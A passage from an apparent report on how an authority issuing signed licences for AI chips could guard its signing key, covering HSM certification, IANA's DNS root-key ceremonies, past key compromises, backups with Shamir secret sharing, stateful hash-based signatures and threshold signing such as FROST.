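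A licence authority should still want the erasure, because it can restore an erased key from an intact copy elsewhere but cannot undo a theft. This holds only if the authority has such a copy and does not expose every copy to the same false alarm. For example, identical modules in one room could all erase their keys if the room overheated.

### What a FIPS certificate covers

Under FIPS 140-3, independent laboratories test a module, and the American standards institute NIST and its Canadian counterpart certify it at one of four levels. The requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, according to the notice of approval in the Federal Register (2019). The two highest levels differ mainly in how much physical attack a module must withstand.

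| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the module | Opening a cover or door triggers erasure | Sensors surround the module, and penetration from any side triggers erasure |
| Extreme voltage or temperature | The maker builds in protection or shows by testing that extremes do no harm | The module must have built-in protection, and must also resist deliberately induced faults |
| Operators | The module identifies each person individually | Each person needs two kinds of proof, such as a card and a password |

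For a certificate, the laboratory checks that the module's functions meet the standard, but it does not search the software for every exploitable mistake. Outsiders can seldom do this search either. In his slides for Black Hat (2024), a security conference, Jean-Philippe Aumasson points out that HSM code is generally proprietary, and so harder to review and fix.

A certificate also covers one exact version of the software, as Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* stresses. An urgent security update can therefore take a module outside its certificate until the laboratory has tested the new version. An authority should decide in advance to install such updates anyway.

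Another gap involves attacks that measure a module's power use or radio emissions without opening it. According to Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-3 added tests for these attacks at its higher levels. But NIST was slow to define what a module must achieve in the tests, and many makers mark the subject as not applicable in their published documentation, so a buyer has to ask whether anyone ran them.

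All remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* (a table in the same document gives the 22nd). The move did not make the modules unsafe, and American agencies may keep using them in existing systems. A licence authority founded now would be building a new system, so if it followed the federal rules it would have to buy from the narrower range of FIPS 140-3 products.

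### The custody of the DNS root key

Few organisations have published as much about guarding a signing key as those that manage the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010, a chain of signatures has allowed computers to check that nobody has altered the directory's answers in transit. The chain starts with the root key, whose public half is stored in software around the world, much as a licence authority's public key would be stored in chips.

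The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which belongs to the non-profit ICANN, holds the private half. It uses the root key only to sign a second key. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the American company Verisign holds this second key and signs the directory with it. Nobody may have a role in controlling both keys.

IANA keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. At each site, the HSMs are kept in a safe inside a safe room, which people can enter only through a guarded ceremony room. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to reach and activate an HSM. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and another opens the safe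 that holds the credentials. Three of seven crypto officers then activate the HSM.

The officers come from the internet's technical community and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. Each keeps a metal key to a deposit box inside the credentials safe, and the box opens only if the administrator uses a second key at the same time. The box holds a smartcard that helps activate the HSM, so an officer carries nothing that would work outside the building. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) includes, so the protection comes from the safes and from needing three cards.

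IANA calculates that if 5% of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a complete group willing to collude would be under one in a million. This calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's, which would not hold if a state recruited or threatened several of them.

IANA (2026) reports that auditors found no exceptions in the custody of the root key for the sixteenth year running. IANA also publishes its scripts and broadcasts its ceremonies, although *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) introduces the people involved as a "secret group".

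### A faulty safe

According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the fortieth ceremony took place on 16 February 2020. IANA had planned it for the 12th, but on the 11th staff doing routine maintenance found that the lock on one of the safes in El Segundo had failed, and the ceremony had to wait until they could open the safe.

The delay did not disrupt the internet. The ceremony was to produce signatures for the quarter starting on 1 April, and it still took place 45 days before then. IANA prepares each quarter's signatures in one sitting, and Verisign publishes them one after another. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA signed for three quarters at once in case people could not travel.

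A licence authority could copy most of IANA's arrangements: the two sites, the separate safes, the outside officers and the published scripts. It could not copy the schedule, because each licence has to match a fresh nonce and so cannot be signed a quarter in advance. At the rate Petrie assumes, a million chips need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the blocks check every licence directly against the public key in mask ROM, as in his design, the matching private key has to be in use all day, whereas IANA's stays in a safe for nearly the whole year. The authority could keep its root key locked away only if the blocks also accepted a replaceable issuing key signed by the root key.

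HSMs also wear out or lose their maker's support. IANA has repeatedly brought new ones into service since 2015. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, explains that IANA created a new root key in April 2023 but abandoned it before it entered service because the modules holding it were reaching the end of their support. IANA chose another manufacturer and created another key in April 2024. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the root of the DNS switched to that key on 11 October 2026.

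An authority whose public key is in mask ROM would not have this option. It would have to move the same private key from one manufacturer's modules to another's, and encrypted key formats are often incompatible. It should test the move with a dummy key before it creates the real one.

### A key ceremony in order

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure for creating, using or copying an important key. It makes the key difficult to copy secretly when it is most exposed, and gives people who were absent some reason to believe that nobody did so. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the stages, and CalyxOS, a much smaller organisation, has described the ceremony it held in January 2026.

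Well before the day the key is created, security staff write a script that lists every step for each participant. They also test each new HSM, seal it in a tamper-evident bag, and record the serial numbers of both.

Even a simple ceremony is worth rehearsing. *Lessons learned* (2026), from the telescope project CCAT, records the surprises in one such ceremony, which two operators held before a witness in April. One surprise was a device label that changed unexpectedly. CCAT corrected its instructions and kept the explanation, so that anyone who later investigates an incident will know which oddities in the record were harmless.

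During the ceremony, the administrator leads, and the internal witness follows the script so that they can attest that everyone kept to it. A system administrator deals with equipment failures but may enter the safe room only under escort. External witnesses, including an auditor, watch without touching anything. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter and Lamb, 2010) first listed these roles, and they have hardly changed since. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room, and cameras record it throughout.

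The computer that gives the HSM its instructions must have no network connection and no hidden software. CalyxOS bought one from a randomly chosen shop just before the ceremony, so that an attacker could not have prepared it, and kept it offline from the first time it was switched on. The ceremony software was on a DVD. The operator computed the disc's hash, a long number that changes if anyone alters the contents, and read it aloud so that everyone could compare it with the expected value. These precautions mattered because the computer briefly held in its ordinary memory the key that protects all the others. It did so because the YubiHSM 2, the model CalyxOS chose, cannot split a key into backup shares by itself.

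Next, the participants check the HSM's bag and serial numbers against the record, reset the module and install the new credentials. The officers activate it, and it generates the key. The administrator announces the key's fingerprint (again a hash), which the witnesses can note down, and exports the public key. The module also produces encrypted copies of the private key for the other site. Finally, the staff deactivate the module, seal it in a fresh bag and return it to the safe.

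IANA does not use a new key until the copies have arrived safely at every site. If anyone loses track of a package on the way, IANA treats the key as compromised and never puts it into service. A licence authority should adopt the same rule and complete every delivery before the chip maker commits the public key to mask ROM. Abandoning a key before that point costs only a few plane tickets, while abandoning it later means losing the chips that carry it.

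Unlike IANA's ceremony, the authority's must also cover delivering the public key to the chip designer, because anyone who swapped the key on the way would control every chip in the production run. The witnesses should check the key's fingerprint again, this time against the final design files. The authority should then sign a trial licence with the real key and check that a simulated block accepts it, and later that the first finished chips do too. These checks would also catch an accidental copying error, which would otherwise leave a whole production run needing licences that nobody could sign.

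### The Calyx review

The Calyx Institute, the non-profit organisation behind CalyxOS, had the security firm Trail of Bits examine the scripts for its key ceremony, which provisions hardware security modules (HSMs). Trail of Bits' *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026) lists three findings from one week's work in January. The main finding, of medium severity, was that the scripts' checks on the factory reset could not rule out rogue administrator keys. The other two were informational. The password for the signing credential had less than 80 bits of randomness, and some keys had capabilities they did not need.

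Several people handle an HSM before the ceremony, and any of them might add an administrator credential. If that credential survived the reset, the new key could end up in a device that a stranger could administer, even if the ceremony followed its script perfectly. CalyxOS reports that it physically reset both of its modules. Other organisations should have the module list every credential it contains and compare the list with the script, since a message that the reset succeeded is weaker evidence.

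The finding matters more to a licence authority than to a phone project. CalyxOS could defeat a targeted attack on its computer by buying it from a randomly chosen shop, but Campana observes that only a few vendors make HSMs. A state that wanted to interfere with the authority's order would therefore have few vendors to watch. The authority could buy through intermediaries and from more than one maker, and have specialists dismantle a few modules.

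### Three failures

In their 2019 talk, Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune described an attack on an HSM from a vendor that supplies large banks and cloud companies. Both worked for Ledger, a French maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. They found that an attacker without a password could take over the HSM through its ordinary command interface and read out all its secrets. The attacker could also install altered firmware that survived later updates. The vendor has since corrected the flaws.

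The attack needed only a connection to the module, so guards and safes would not have prevented it. A gateway that let through only correctly formed licence requests would have made the attack much harder. Independent review of the code before purchase might have found the flaws earlier. If the authority divided its signing power between modules from different makers, a flaw in one product would not expose all of that power.

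In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a weakness in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. While such a chip made an ECDSA signature, its electromagnetic emissions revealed enough to work out the private key. An attacker needed a few minutes of physical access to the device and about €10,000 of equipment. The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through some 80 certification evaluations conducted under a different scheme from FIPS. Older versions of the YubiHSM 2 were among the affected products.

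Custody like IANA's would have helped here, because a thief would have had to take an HSM out of a safe, get it past several people, and work on it undisturbed.

Sony lost a signing key for its PlayStation 3 console because the key could be calculated from its signatures, without anyone entering a building or touching an HSM. Every ECDSA signature needs a new secret random number, which is separate from the nonce that a chip sends out. A signature gives one equation with two unknowns, the private key and this random number, so a single signature reveals neither. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same number every time, so two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns, which anyone could solve. With the private key, people could sign their own software and the console would run it. Sony could not simply switch to another key, because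 consoles already sold trusted the matching public key.

A sound random number generator inside an HSM would have prevented the mistake. So would deterministic ECDSA, a later method that calculates the secret number from the private key and the message, so that different messages get different numbers. Even a slight bias in these numbers can expose the key to someone who collects enough signatures. This is a particular risk for a licence authority, because it would send out two billion signatures a day and any chip owner could legally collect them. The authority should also check each signature for a repeated number before releasing it, because the chip owner can make the same check afterwards.

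### A sealed module and a false request

Even a module without these flaws checks only who is requesting a signature. CalyxOS acknowledges that the operator of its HSM could not extract the keys but could still "sign arbitrary things" with them, such as a malicious app. An intruder with an operator's credential could misuse a licence authority's module in the same way.

The signing device itself can do some of the checking. Aumasson describes modules that enforce signed rules about who must approve a request. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* proposes a device that signs only what already appears in a public log, so a false licence would at least leave evidence. Neither device could detect whether the chip named in a request had been stolen.

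IANA can rely on people to check that a signing request is genuine. Before it signs Verisign's key, someone from Verisign whom the participants know can read out the hash of the request, in person or over a loudspeaker, while the participants compare it with their own copy. That works for a ceremony held four times a year, but at 23,000 licences a second, software has to decide which requests reach the HSM, and the HSM will sign whatever that software sends.

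## Backing up the key and recovering from its loss

An HSM that erases its key when it detects tampering is safe only if there is another copy of the key. The German electronic health card project did not have one. In July 2009 the news site The H reported that an HSM had deleted the project's root signing key during a power failure. The project could no longer issue cards that matched the existing ones, so it had to replace every card in its trial. The contractor that ran the HSM and gematik, the company in charge of the card, then disagreed about who had decided to do without a backup.

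Plastic cards are cheap to replace, but if a licence authority lost a key whose public half was in mask ROM, chip owners would have to replace hardware worth more than $60,000 per chip at the server prices above.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose each copy of the key has a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft in any one year, independently of the others. With three copies, the authority loses the key only if it loses all three, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. But a thief needs only one copy, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Each further copy makes total loss a hundred times less likely and adds almost one percentage point to the chance of theft.

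The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if somebody notices and replaces each lost copy within the year. If nobody checks for ten years, each copy has a 9.6% chance of having failed by then, and the chance that all three have failed is about one in 1,100. With yearly checks and replacements, that chance would be one in 100,000. Checks cannot undo a theft, and the chance that someone steals at least one of the three copies over the same ten years is 26%.

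The weakest assumption is that the copies fail independently. A mistaken command sent to all sites, for example, could destroy every copy at once. If the chance of such an event is one in a thousand each year, the yearly chance of total loss is also about one in a thousand, however many copies the authority makes.

Petrie recommends encrypting the backups and spreading them geographically. A thief can't use an encrypted copy without the encryption key, so the authority can make as many encrypted copies as it likes. However, it must then protect the encryption key. Losing that key makes every encrypted copy useless, and storing it beside a copy lets a thief take both. Encryption still helps, because the encryption key is needed only in an emergency and can stay in a vault, but the authority must again choose between keeping one copy of that key and keeping several.

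### Shamir's secret sharing

Cutting the key in half and storing the halves separately is a poor solution. Losing either half loses the key, and a thief who steals one half could compute the other. Half of a 256-bit ECDSA key leaves only 128 bits unknown, and known methods that use the public key would find them in about 2⁶⁴ steps, which is within reach of a large computing cluster.

Adi Shamir published a much better method in 1979. It turns a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, but fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

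A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which every result is the remainder after dividing by 11, so the only numbers are 0 to 10. Let the secret be 7. The person dividing it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, which has the value 7 at x = 0. The shares are the line's values at other points:

- At x = 1, 7 + 3 = 10, so the share is 10.
- At x = 2, 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
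- At x = 3, 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

Suppose the holders of the first and third shares meet. The value goes from 10 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. This change covers two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret.

Working alone, the first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, and a secret of 4 would require a slope of 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share leaves all eleven secrets as likely as they were before. No computer, including a quantum computer, could work out the secret from this share alone, because the share contains no information about it.

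To require three shares instead of two, the divider uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher values of *k* need higher-degree curves. A real scheme works modulo a prime number of about 256 bits, and each share is as long as the key. With the same 1% risks for each share as for each copy above, the odds are:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key in a year | Chance that a thief gets the key in a year |
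|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 1% |
| Three copies | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Three shares, any two rebuild the key | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Five shares, any three rebuild the key | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Seven shares, any three rebuild the key | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 29,000 |

With five shares and a quorum of three, the key is about ten times more likely to be lost than with three copies, but about 3,000 times less likely to be stolen. An authority that feared loss more than theft could add shares without raising the quorum, as in the last row. The very small figures should not be taken literally, because a single event that hits several shares is a far more likely cause of loss or theft than separate incidents.

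A patient thief could steal one share every few years until he had enough. The holders can prevent this by replacing their shares from time to time without changing the secret. In the example, adding the random line 5x, which is zero at x = 0, changes the shares to 4, 1 and 9, which still give 7. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong secret. For instance, the old share 10 at x = 1 and the new share 9 at x = 3 give 5. The holders must also destroy the old shares, because any two of them still rebuild the key.

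Shamir's scheme does not detect a false or damaged share. If the third holder brings 6 instead of 5, the calculation runs normally but gives the wrong secret, 1. The participants can easily check a recovered signing key by computing its public key and comparing it with the one in the chips. If the two don't match, a spare holder can help find the bad share.

The main weakness of splitting the key into shares is that the holders must combine them before anyone can use the key. The whole key then exists on one machine, and an attacker who controls that machine can take it without having any shares. The key is exposed in the same way when it is first split. Threshold signatures, described in the next section, let the holders sign without ever rebuilding the key.

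For backups, an authority can reduce the exposure by combining the two methods. It encrypts the signing key, stores the encrypted copies at several sites, and divides only the encryption key into shares. If the HSM can rebuild the encryption key itself, neither key appears outside it in readable form. IANA used this arrangement when it created the first DNS root key in 2010. It gave smartcards to seven people from different countries, who took them home. Any five of them could rebuild the key that encrypted the backups. None of the seven was a crypto officer, the role that activates the HSMs at ordinary ceremonies.

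### Where to keep the copies

IANA's two sites are on opposite sides of the United States, so no single earthquake, flood or power cut is likely to affect both. But because they are in the same country, one court could order the surrender of everything in them. An international licence authority would probably want to keep its key shares in several countries.

The quorum limits how many shares one country should hold. A government that can seize *k* of the *n* shares can rebuild the encryption key, and one that can withhold *n* − *k* + 1 of them can prevent a recovery. With five shares and a quorum of three, both numbers are three, so no country should hold more than two shares and the authority needs to spread them across at least three countries. The same limit applies to anything else that shares have in common, such as an HSM maker, a storage company or an administrator. But spreading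 shares across more countries slows recovery, since the holders may need visas or flights when borders are closed.

Using HSMs from different makers protects against a flaw or false alarm that affects one product, but it makes moving the key harder. In a NIST forum discussion (Moody, *Update on SP 800-208*, 2024), Jim Goodman of the HSM maker Crypto4A listed requirements his company had collected from customers who sign firmware. These customers need a backup scheme that lets keys move from one vendor to another and doesn't depend on knowing in advance how many devices the key will need in its lifetime.

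To move an ordinary ECDSA key to a new module, the operator usually loads the same encryption key into both modules. The old module encrypts the signing key in a standard format and the new one decrypts it. However, some modules release keys only to modules from the same maker. The operator may also have ruled out the transfer when it created the key, because in the PKCS#11 interface a key created as non-extractable can never become extractable. Before it creates the key, the authority therefore has to decide how it will leave its HSM supplier.

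How long a backup lasts depends partly on its medium. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that storage media degrade and that more complex devices are more likely to fail, so an HSM is a less durable archive than a compact disc. An encrypted signing key is short enough that the authority could also print it on paper or engrave it in steel.

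Storing copies far apart does not protect them from an administrator or malware that can reach every site through the network. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware hit the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to Andy Greenberg in *Wired* (2018), Maersk kept its directory of users and permissions on about 150 servers that copied their data to one another. Its engineers had relied on this copying as their backup, and NotPetya wiped nearly all of the servers. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so staff flew the disk to London.

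A signing key is much smaller than the directory Maersk lost and, unlike the directory, never changes, so a licence authority has no reason to keep its backups synchronised or even switched on. It should keep at least one complete set of backups offline, under administrators who have no access to the live modules. For copies that must stay online, it can delay deletion. Amazon's key management service, for example, waits between 7 and 30 days before deleting a key, and the customer can cancel the deletion during that time. A tamper alarm must still erase the key at once.

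### Restoring the key before the licences run out

After a key is lost, chips stop working as their licences run out, so each hour of recovery loses more chip time than the one before. An outage of *T* hours loses *NT*²/(2*L*) chip-hours, where *N* is the number of chips and *L* is the licence length in hours. This assumes that *T* is no longer than *L*, and that owners renew at different times and only when their allowance reaches zero. For a million chips on one-day licences, an eight-hour outage loses 1.3 million chip-hours, worth about $3.7 million at the October rental price, and a sixteen-hour outage loses four times as much.

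Early renewal would avoid these losses. A security block adds each new licence to its remaining allowance, so owners who renew one-day licences with half a day remaining always have at least twelve hours left, unless a chip restarts. The authority then has twelve hours to restore the key before any chip stops for lack of a licence. A week's reserve would give the authority much more time, but a chip could also run for a week after the authority had decided to stop it. An authority that keeps the reserve short so that it can stop chips quickly must be able to restore its key within that time.

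The recovery itself could go as follows:

1. Staff confirm that the key is gone. A network fault, a full log or a locked password also stops an HSM from signing, and someone who resets the module in a hurry may erase a key that was intact.
2. They switch signing to a working module at another site. In most incidents this is enough, and the backups stay in their safes.
3. If no working module has the key, they look for the cause before they bring a backup near the system, since malware that erased the first module could erase its replacement. They also consider whether the person who destroyed the key copied it first.
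4. They call in the share holders, and more of them than the quorum requires, using telephone numbers on paper.
5. The holders load their shares into a new HSM from sealed stock. The module rebuilds the encryption key and decrypts the signing key. Staff compare its public key with the one in the chips and sign a licence for a test chip.
6. The authority resumes issuing licences, beginning with the chips that have the least allowance left. It then makes new backups and replaces the shares.

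Staff may not understand an attack before the twelve-hour deadline, and if the authority waits until they do to restore the key, it will stop chips that it could have kept running. As a compromise, it could restore the key to an isolated module at a site the attacker has not reached, and carry licence requests there on storage devices. Petrie already suggests carrying requests this way when networks fail. At ten kilobytes per chip, the requests of a million chips take up only ten gigabytes.

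A recovery plan that requires access to every site will sometimes miss the deadline. The faulty safe in El Segundo delayed IANA's ceremony by four days, even though there was no attacker or emergency. If licences lasted one day, a similar delay in recovering a lost key would stop every chip.

### Restore drills

Staff notice within seconds when the live key disappears, but they may not discover that a backup is useless until they need it, which can be years later. In December 2021, a customer of Prime Trust, an American company that held cryptocurrency for other businesses, asked to withdraw a large amount of ether. The company found that it no longer had the keys to one of its older wallets, where it had been directing customers' deposits for much of the year. Cryptocurrency can move only with a valid signature, so Prime Trust could not withdraw the money. It filed for bankruptcy in August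 2023, and according to filings in that case, it had spent about $76 million of customers' cash on replacement ether.

A licence authority has more reason than Prime Trust had to find out early if a backup doesn't work. Prime Trust could buy more ether on the open market, but a licence authority cannot buy another private key that matches the number in its chips.

The simplest check is to ask every holder to show that they still have their share. *The Guardian* reported in 2014 that IANA's seven backup holders each sent in a yearly photograph of themselves with their key and that day's newspaper. This would reveal a lost card or a holder who had died, but not a card that had stopped working.

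Staff can also rehearse the whole recovery with a dummy key. That tests the people, the travel and the equipment without putting the real key at risk, but it leaves the real shares untested. To test those, the holders have to restore the real key to a spare HSM, sign a test licence and then erase the module. Each test of this kind creates another copy of the key for a few hours and brings together people who could misuse it. It seems reasonable to rehearse with the dummy key several times a year and restore the real one perhaps once a year.

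A drill is more informative if the organisers make it difficult, for example by closing one site, barring two holders from taking part, and giving no warning. They should time it from the first alarm to the first valid licence and compare the result with the licence time that owners have in reserve. If the drill takes fifteen hours and owners have only twelve in reserve, the authority must either speed up the recovery or have owners renew earlier.

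Wiggers and colleagues add that training is a recurring expense when a key has to last ten or twenty years, because each generation of staff must train its successors. They also warn that people can accumulate roles as they change jobs. An administrator who later becomes a share holder may have more access than anyone intended, so the authority should review who holds which roles whenever somebody changes jobs.

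### Licences held in reserve

The authority could also prepare for the loss of its key by signing licences in advance. This is impossible with Petrie's main design, because each licence must match a random nonce that the block has not yet produced.

Petrie's variant without a random number generator makes it possible to sign licences in advance. Each block forms its nonce by joining its fixed identity number to a count of the licences it has used, and it advances the count by permanently setting one bit of memory. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits are enough for daily licences over five years. He does not discuss signing in advance, but the authority could work out every block's next thirty nonces by itself. For a million chips with a thousand blocks each, a month of daily licences would need 30 billion signatures. At 64 bytes each, they would take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single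 disk.

If owners held these licences, their chips could run for up to a month after the key was destroyed, and could restart during that time, though each restart would use up a licence. But the chips could also run for up to a month after the authority had decided to stop them. The owners could also save the licences for later, because the block has no clock. A smuggler could store a chip with its thirty licences and start it two years later.

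The authority could instead keep the reserve in its own vault and release it only in an emergency. A thief who stole the reserve would get only a month of work from whichever listed chips he could obtain, whereas the signing key would give him unlimited work from every chip. The authority could limit the damage further by encrypting the reserve and leaving out chips that their owners had reported missing.

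A reserve is useful only if the chip can run entirely on counter-based blocks. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip so that one flaw does not defeat them all, and any block with a random nonce would still stop when its allowance ran out. He also notes that writing to the permanent memory needs a high voltage from outside the block. An attacker who cut off that voltage might stop the counter from advancing, and could then use one licence repeatedly. Accepting this weakness in every block just to have a reserve would be hard to justify, because a well-rehearsed backup provides most of the same benefit.

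### Signatures that resist backup

Everything so far depends on a restored copy of the key being as good as the original, which is true of ECDSA but not of stateful hash-based signatures. An authority might choose these signatures because a quantum computer is not expected to break them. NIST approved two such schemes, XMSS and LMS, in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (SP 800-208; Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020).

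The private key in these schemes is a large collection of one-time keys, which the signer usually derives from a single secret seed. A tree of hashes combines their public halves into one short public key. The simplest kind of one-time key has two secret numbers for each bit of the message digest, and the signature reveals one number from each pair, depending on the bit's value. If the signer reuses the key for a different message, the second signature reveals the other number wherever the two digests differ. An attacker can then combine the revealed numbers to forge signatures on other messages. XMSS and LMS use a more compact version with the same weakness, so the signer needs a counter, called the state, to record which one-time keys it has used.

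An ordinary backup preserves an old value of the counter. Suppose staff make a backup when the counter is at 1,000, and the HSM fails at 5,000. The restored module starts again at 1,001 and reuses 4,000 one-time keys. At the signing rate Petrie's figures imply, restoring a backup only one second old would lead to 23,000 reused keys.

In 2020, NIST forbade such backups. NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS* explains that keys and signatures must be generated in hardware modules that never export the secret material. wolfSSL's *Special Rules for LMS and XMSS* quotes a further requirement that these modules have at least Level 3 physical security. The operator must therefore prepare for failures in another way. Wiggers's *Hash-based Signatures* (2026), the February draft of the guidance cited above, describes two methods from SP 800-208.

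One way to guard against losing a signing key is to create several key pairs in separate modules and have the device accept signatures from any of them. For AI chips, this would mean putting all the public keys in mask ROM at the start, which takes extra space in every security block. The other way is to have a root module sign the public keys of several subordinate modules, which then sign the messages. If the root module fails, the subordinates keep working but nobody can add more. The operator therefore has to buy enough modules at the start to last the life of the system, which may be twenty years. Wiggers puts the expected life of a module at five to ten years.

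The draft also proposes a backup method that goes beyond the 2020 rules. While the root module still works, it signs extra sets of unused one-time keys. The operator exports the seed of each set, together with the root's signature, and deletes the set from the module. After a disaster, staff load one unused seed into a new module and destroy every stored copy of that seed. The new module can start from the beginning of the set because none of its keys has signed anything. The method works only if staff destroy every copy, so they must know exactly how many there are.

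Manufacturers complained about the export ban, and Moody announced in November 2024 that NIST would revise it. The revision was still under way in April 2026, according to ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026). In the forum, Simo Sorce of the software company Red Hat asked why anyone should bother, since NIST had already approved a hash-based scheme that needs no counter and whose keys can be safely restored from an ordinary backup. Sebastien Riou of PQShield, which designs cryptographic hardware, replied that LMS lets a device check its firmware faster at start-up.

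The number of signatures needed probably makes stateful schemes unsuitable for everyday licences. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (2025) puts the maximum number of signatures from one key pair under the approved settings at 2⁴⁰ for LMS and 2⁶⁰ for XMSS. At two billion licences a day, an LMS key would run out after 18 months. An XMSS key would last indefinitely, but every signing module would have to update its counter reliably before releasing each signature, thousands of times a second, and no two modules could ever use the same number. Wiggers and colleagues advise most applications, especially those that may sign without limit, to use one of the newer schemes that need no counter. A stateful scheme would suit a root key better, since the authority would use the key only a few times a year and witnesses could record the counter at each ceremony.

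## Requiring several parties to sign

Even if a backup is divided among several people, one administrator with the right credential could still use the live signing module to license any chip, and a government could order him to do it. To prevent this, Petrie suggests a quorum, a rule that any *k* of *n* named holders must act together before a licence is valid. He gives multisignatures as an example. An authority could also build a quorum from operator cards or threshold signatures. The method determines what a thief has to steal and whether a holder can be replaced.

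### Cards, multisignatures and threshold signatures

Operator cards are the simplest method. One HSM holds the signing key, and a quorum of people with smartcards must activate it, such as three of the seven crypto officers at IANA's ceremonies. The whole key exists inside the HSM while the HSM is active. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature, so it cannot detect whether a quorum was involved. If a card holder leaves, the authority issues a new set of cards and destroys the old one.

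The cards control when the module is switched on, not what it signs. IANA's officers can follow every signature because they make only a few at a time. A licence authority's module would have to stay active all day, so three officers who inserted their cards in the morning would in effect approve everything the software sent until evening. An attacker who found a flaw in the module could take the whole key without any cards.

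With multisignatures, each holder has a separate key pair and signs the licence independently, so a thief has to steal keys from *k* different holders to produce a licence. The chip stores all *n* public keys and counts the signatures itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the procedure as a short program for firmware updates, and it would work equally well for licences. The chip takes the signatures one at a time. It ignores any signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted, checks the signature against that signer's public key, and accepts the message once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

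The chip must check that each signature comes from a different signer. A key holder can produce any number of different valid ECDSA signatures on the same licence, so a chip that counted signatures instead of signers would let one holder reach the quorum alone.

Multisignatures need little extra space on the chip. Five ECDSA public keys take up 320 bytes, compared with 64 for one, and a security block could check the signatures one after another with the same circuit. A greater problem is that public keys in mask ROM can't be replaced, so a lost or stolen key affects the chip for the rest of its life. Suppose a chip requires signatures from three of five holders. If one holder loses a key, three of the other four must sign every licence. If a thief copies one key, he needs only two of the other four to forge a licence.

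In a threshold signature scheme, *n* holders each have a share of one signing key, and any *k* of them can jointly compute an ordinary signature without ever assembling the key. The chip stores only one public key and checks one signature. The holders can issue new shares to a different group, and even change *k* and *n*, without changing the chip. They must then destroy the old shares, because *k* former holders who kept theirs could still sign.

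| | Where the whole key exists | What the chip stores and checks | Replacing a holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator cards | In the HSM while it is active | One public key, one signature | New cards, same chip |
| Multisignature | Nowhere, since there are *n* separate keys | *n* public keys, *k* signatures | Needs a new list in the chip, which mask ROM rules out |
| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders create their shares jointly | One public key, one signature | New shares, same chip |

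One advantage of multisignatures over threshold signatures is that anyone can see who signed. A threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so an inquiry into a false licence would depend on the holders' logs. Neither method can easily show that a holder did *not* sign something. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, this would probably take evidence from every device containing that holder's key.

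Petrie's security blocks would also allow a cruder quorum that doesn't require counting signatures. The designer could divide the blocks on each chip into three groups and give each group a different holder's public key. The chip's results are worthless if a third of its blocks stop, so the owner would need licences from all three holders. But this method can only require all the holders to sign, so losing any one key would stop the chips.

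### How FROST produces one signature

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies a threshold method for Schnorr signatures. It comes from a research group of internet engineers and cryptographers and is not an official internet standard.

An ordinary Schnorr signer has a private key *s*. For each message, the signer picks a new secret random number *r* and computes a point *R* on an elliptic curve, from which nobody can work backwards to *r*. The signer then hashes *R*, the public key and the message to get a number *c*, called the challenge, and calculates

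*z* = *r* + *cs*.

The signature consists of *R* and *z*. The formula for *z* multiplies the private key only by *c*, which is public, and the rest is addition, so several people can each calculate a part of *z* and add the parts together.

In FROST, the holders have Shamir shares of *s*, and a computer called the coordinator passes messages between them. The coordinator needs no secrets. Signing a licence takes two rounds:

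1. The coordinator chooses at least *k* holders. Each picks two new random numbers, *d* and *e*, keeps them secret, and sends the coordinator the matching curve points, called commitments.
2. The coordinator sends the licence and the full list of commitments to each chosen holder.
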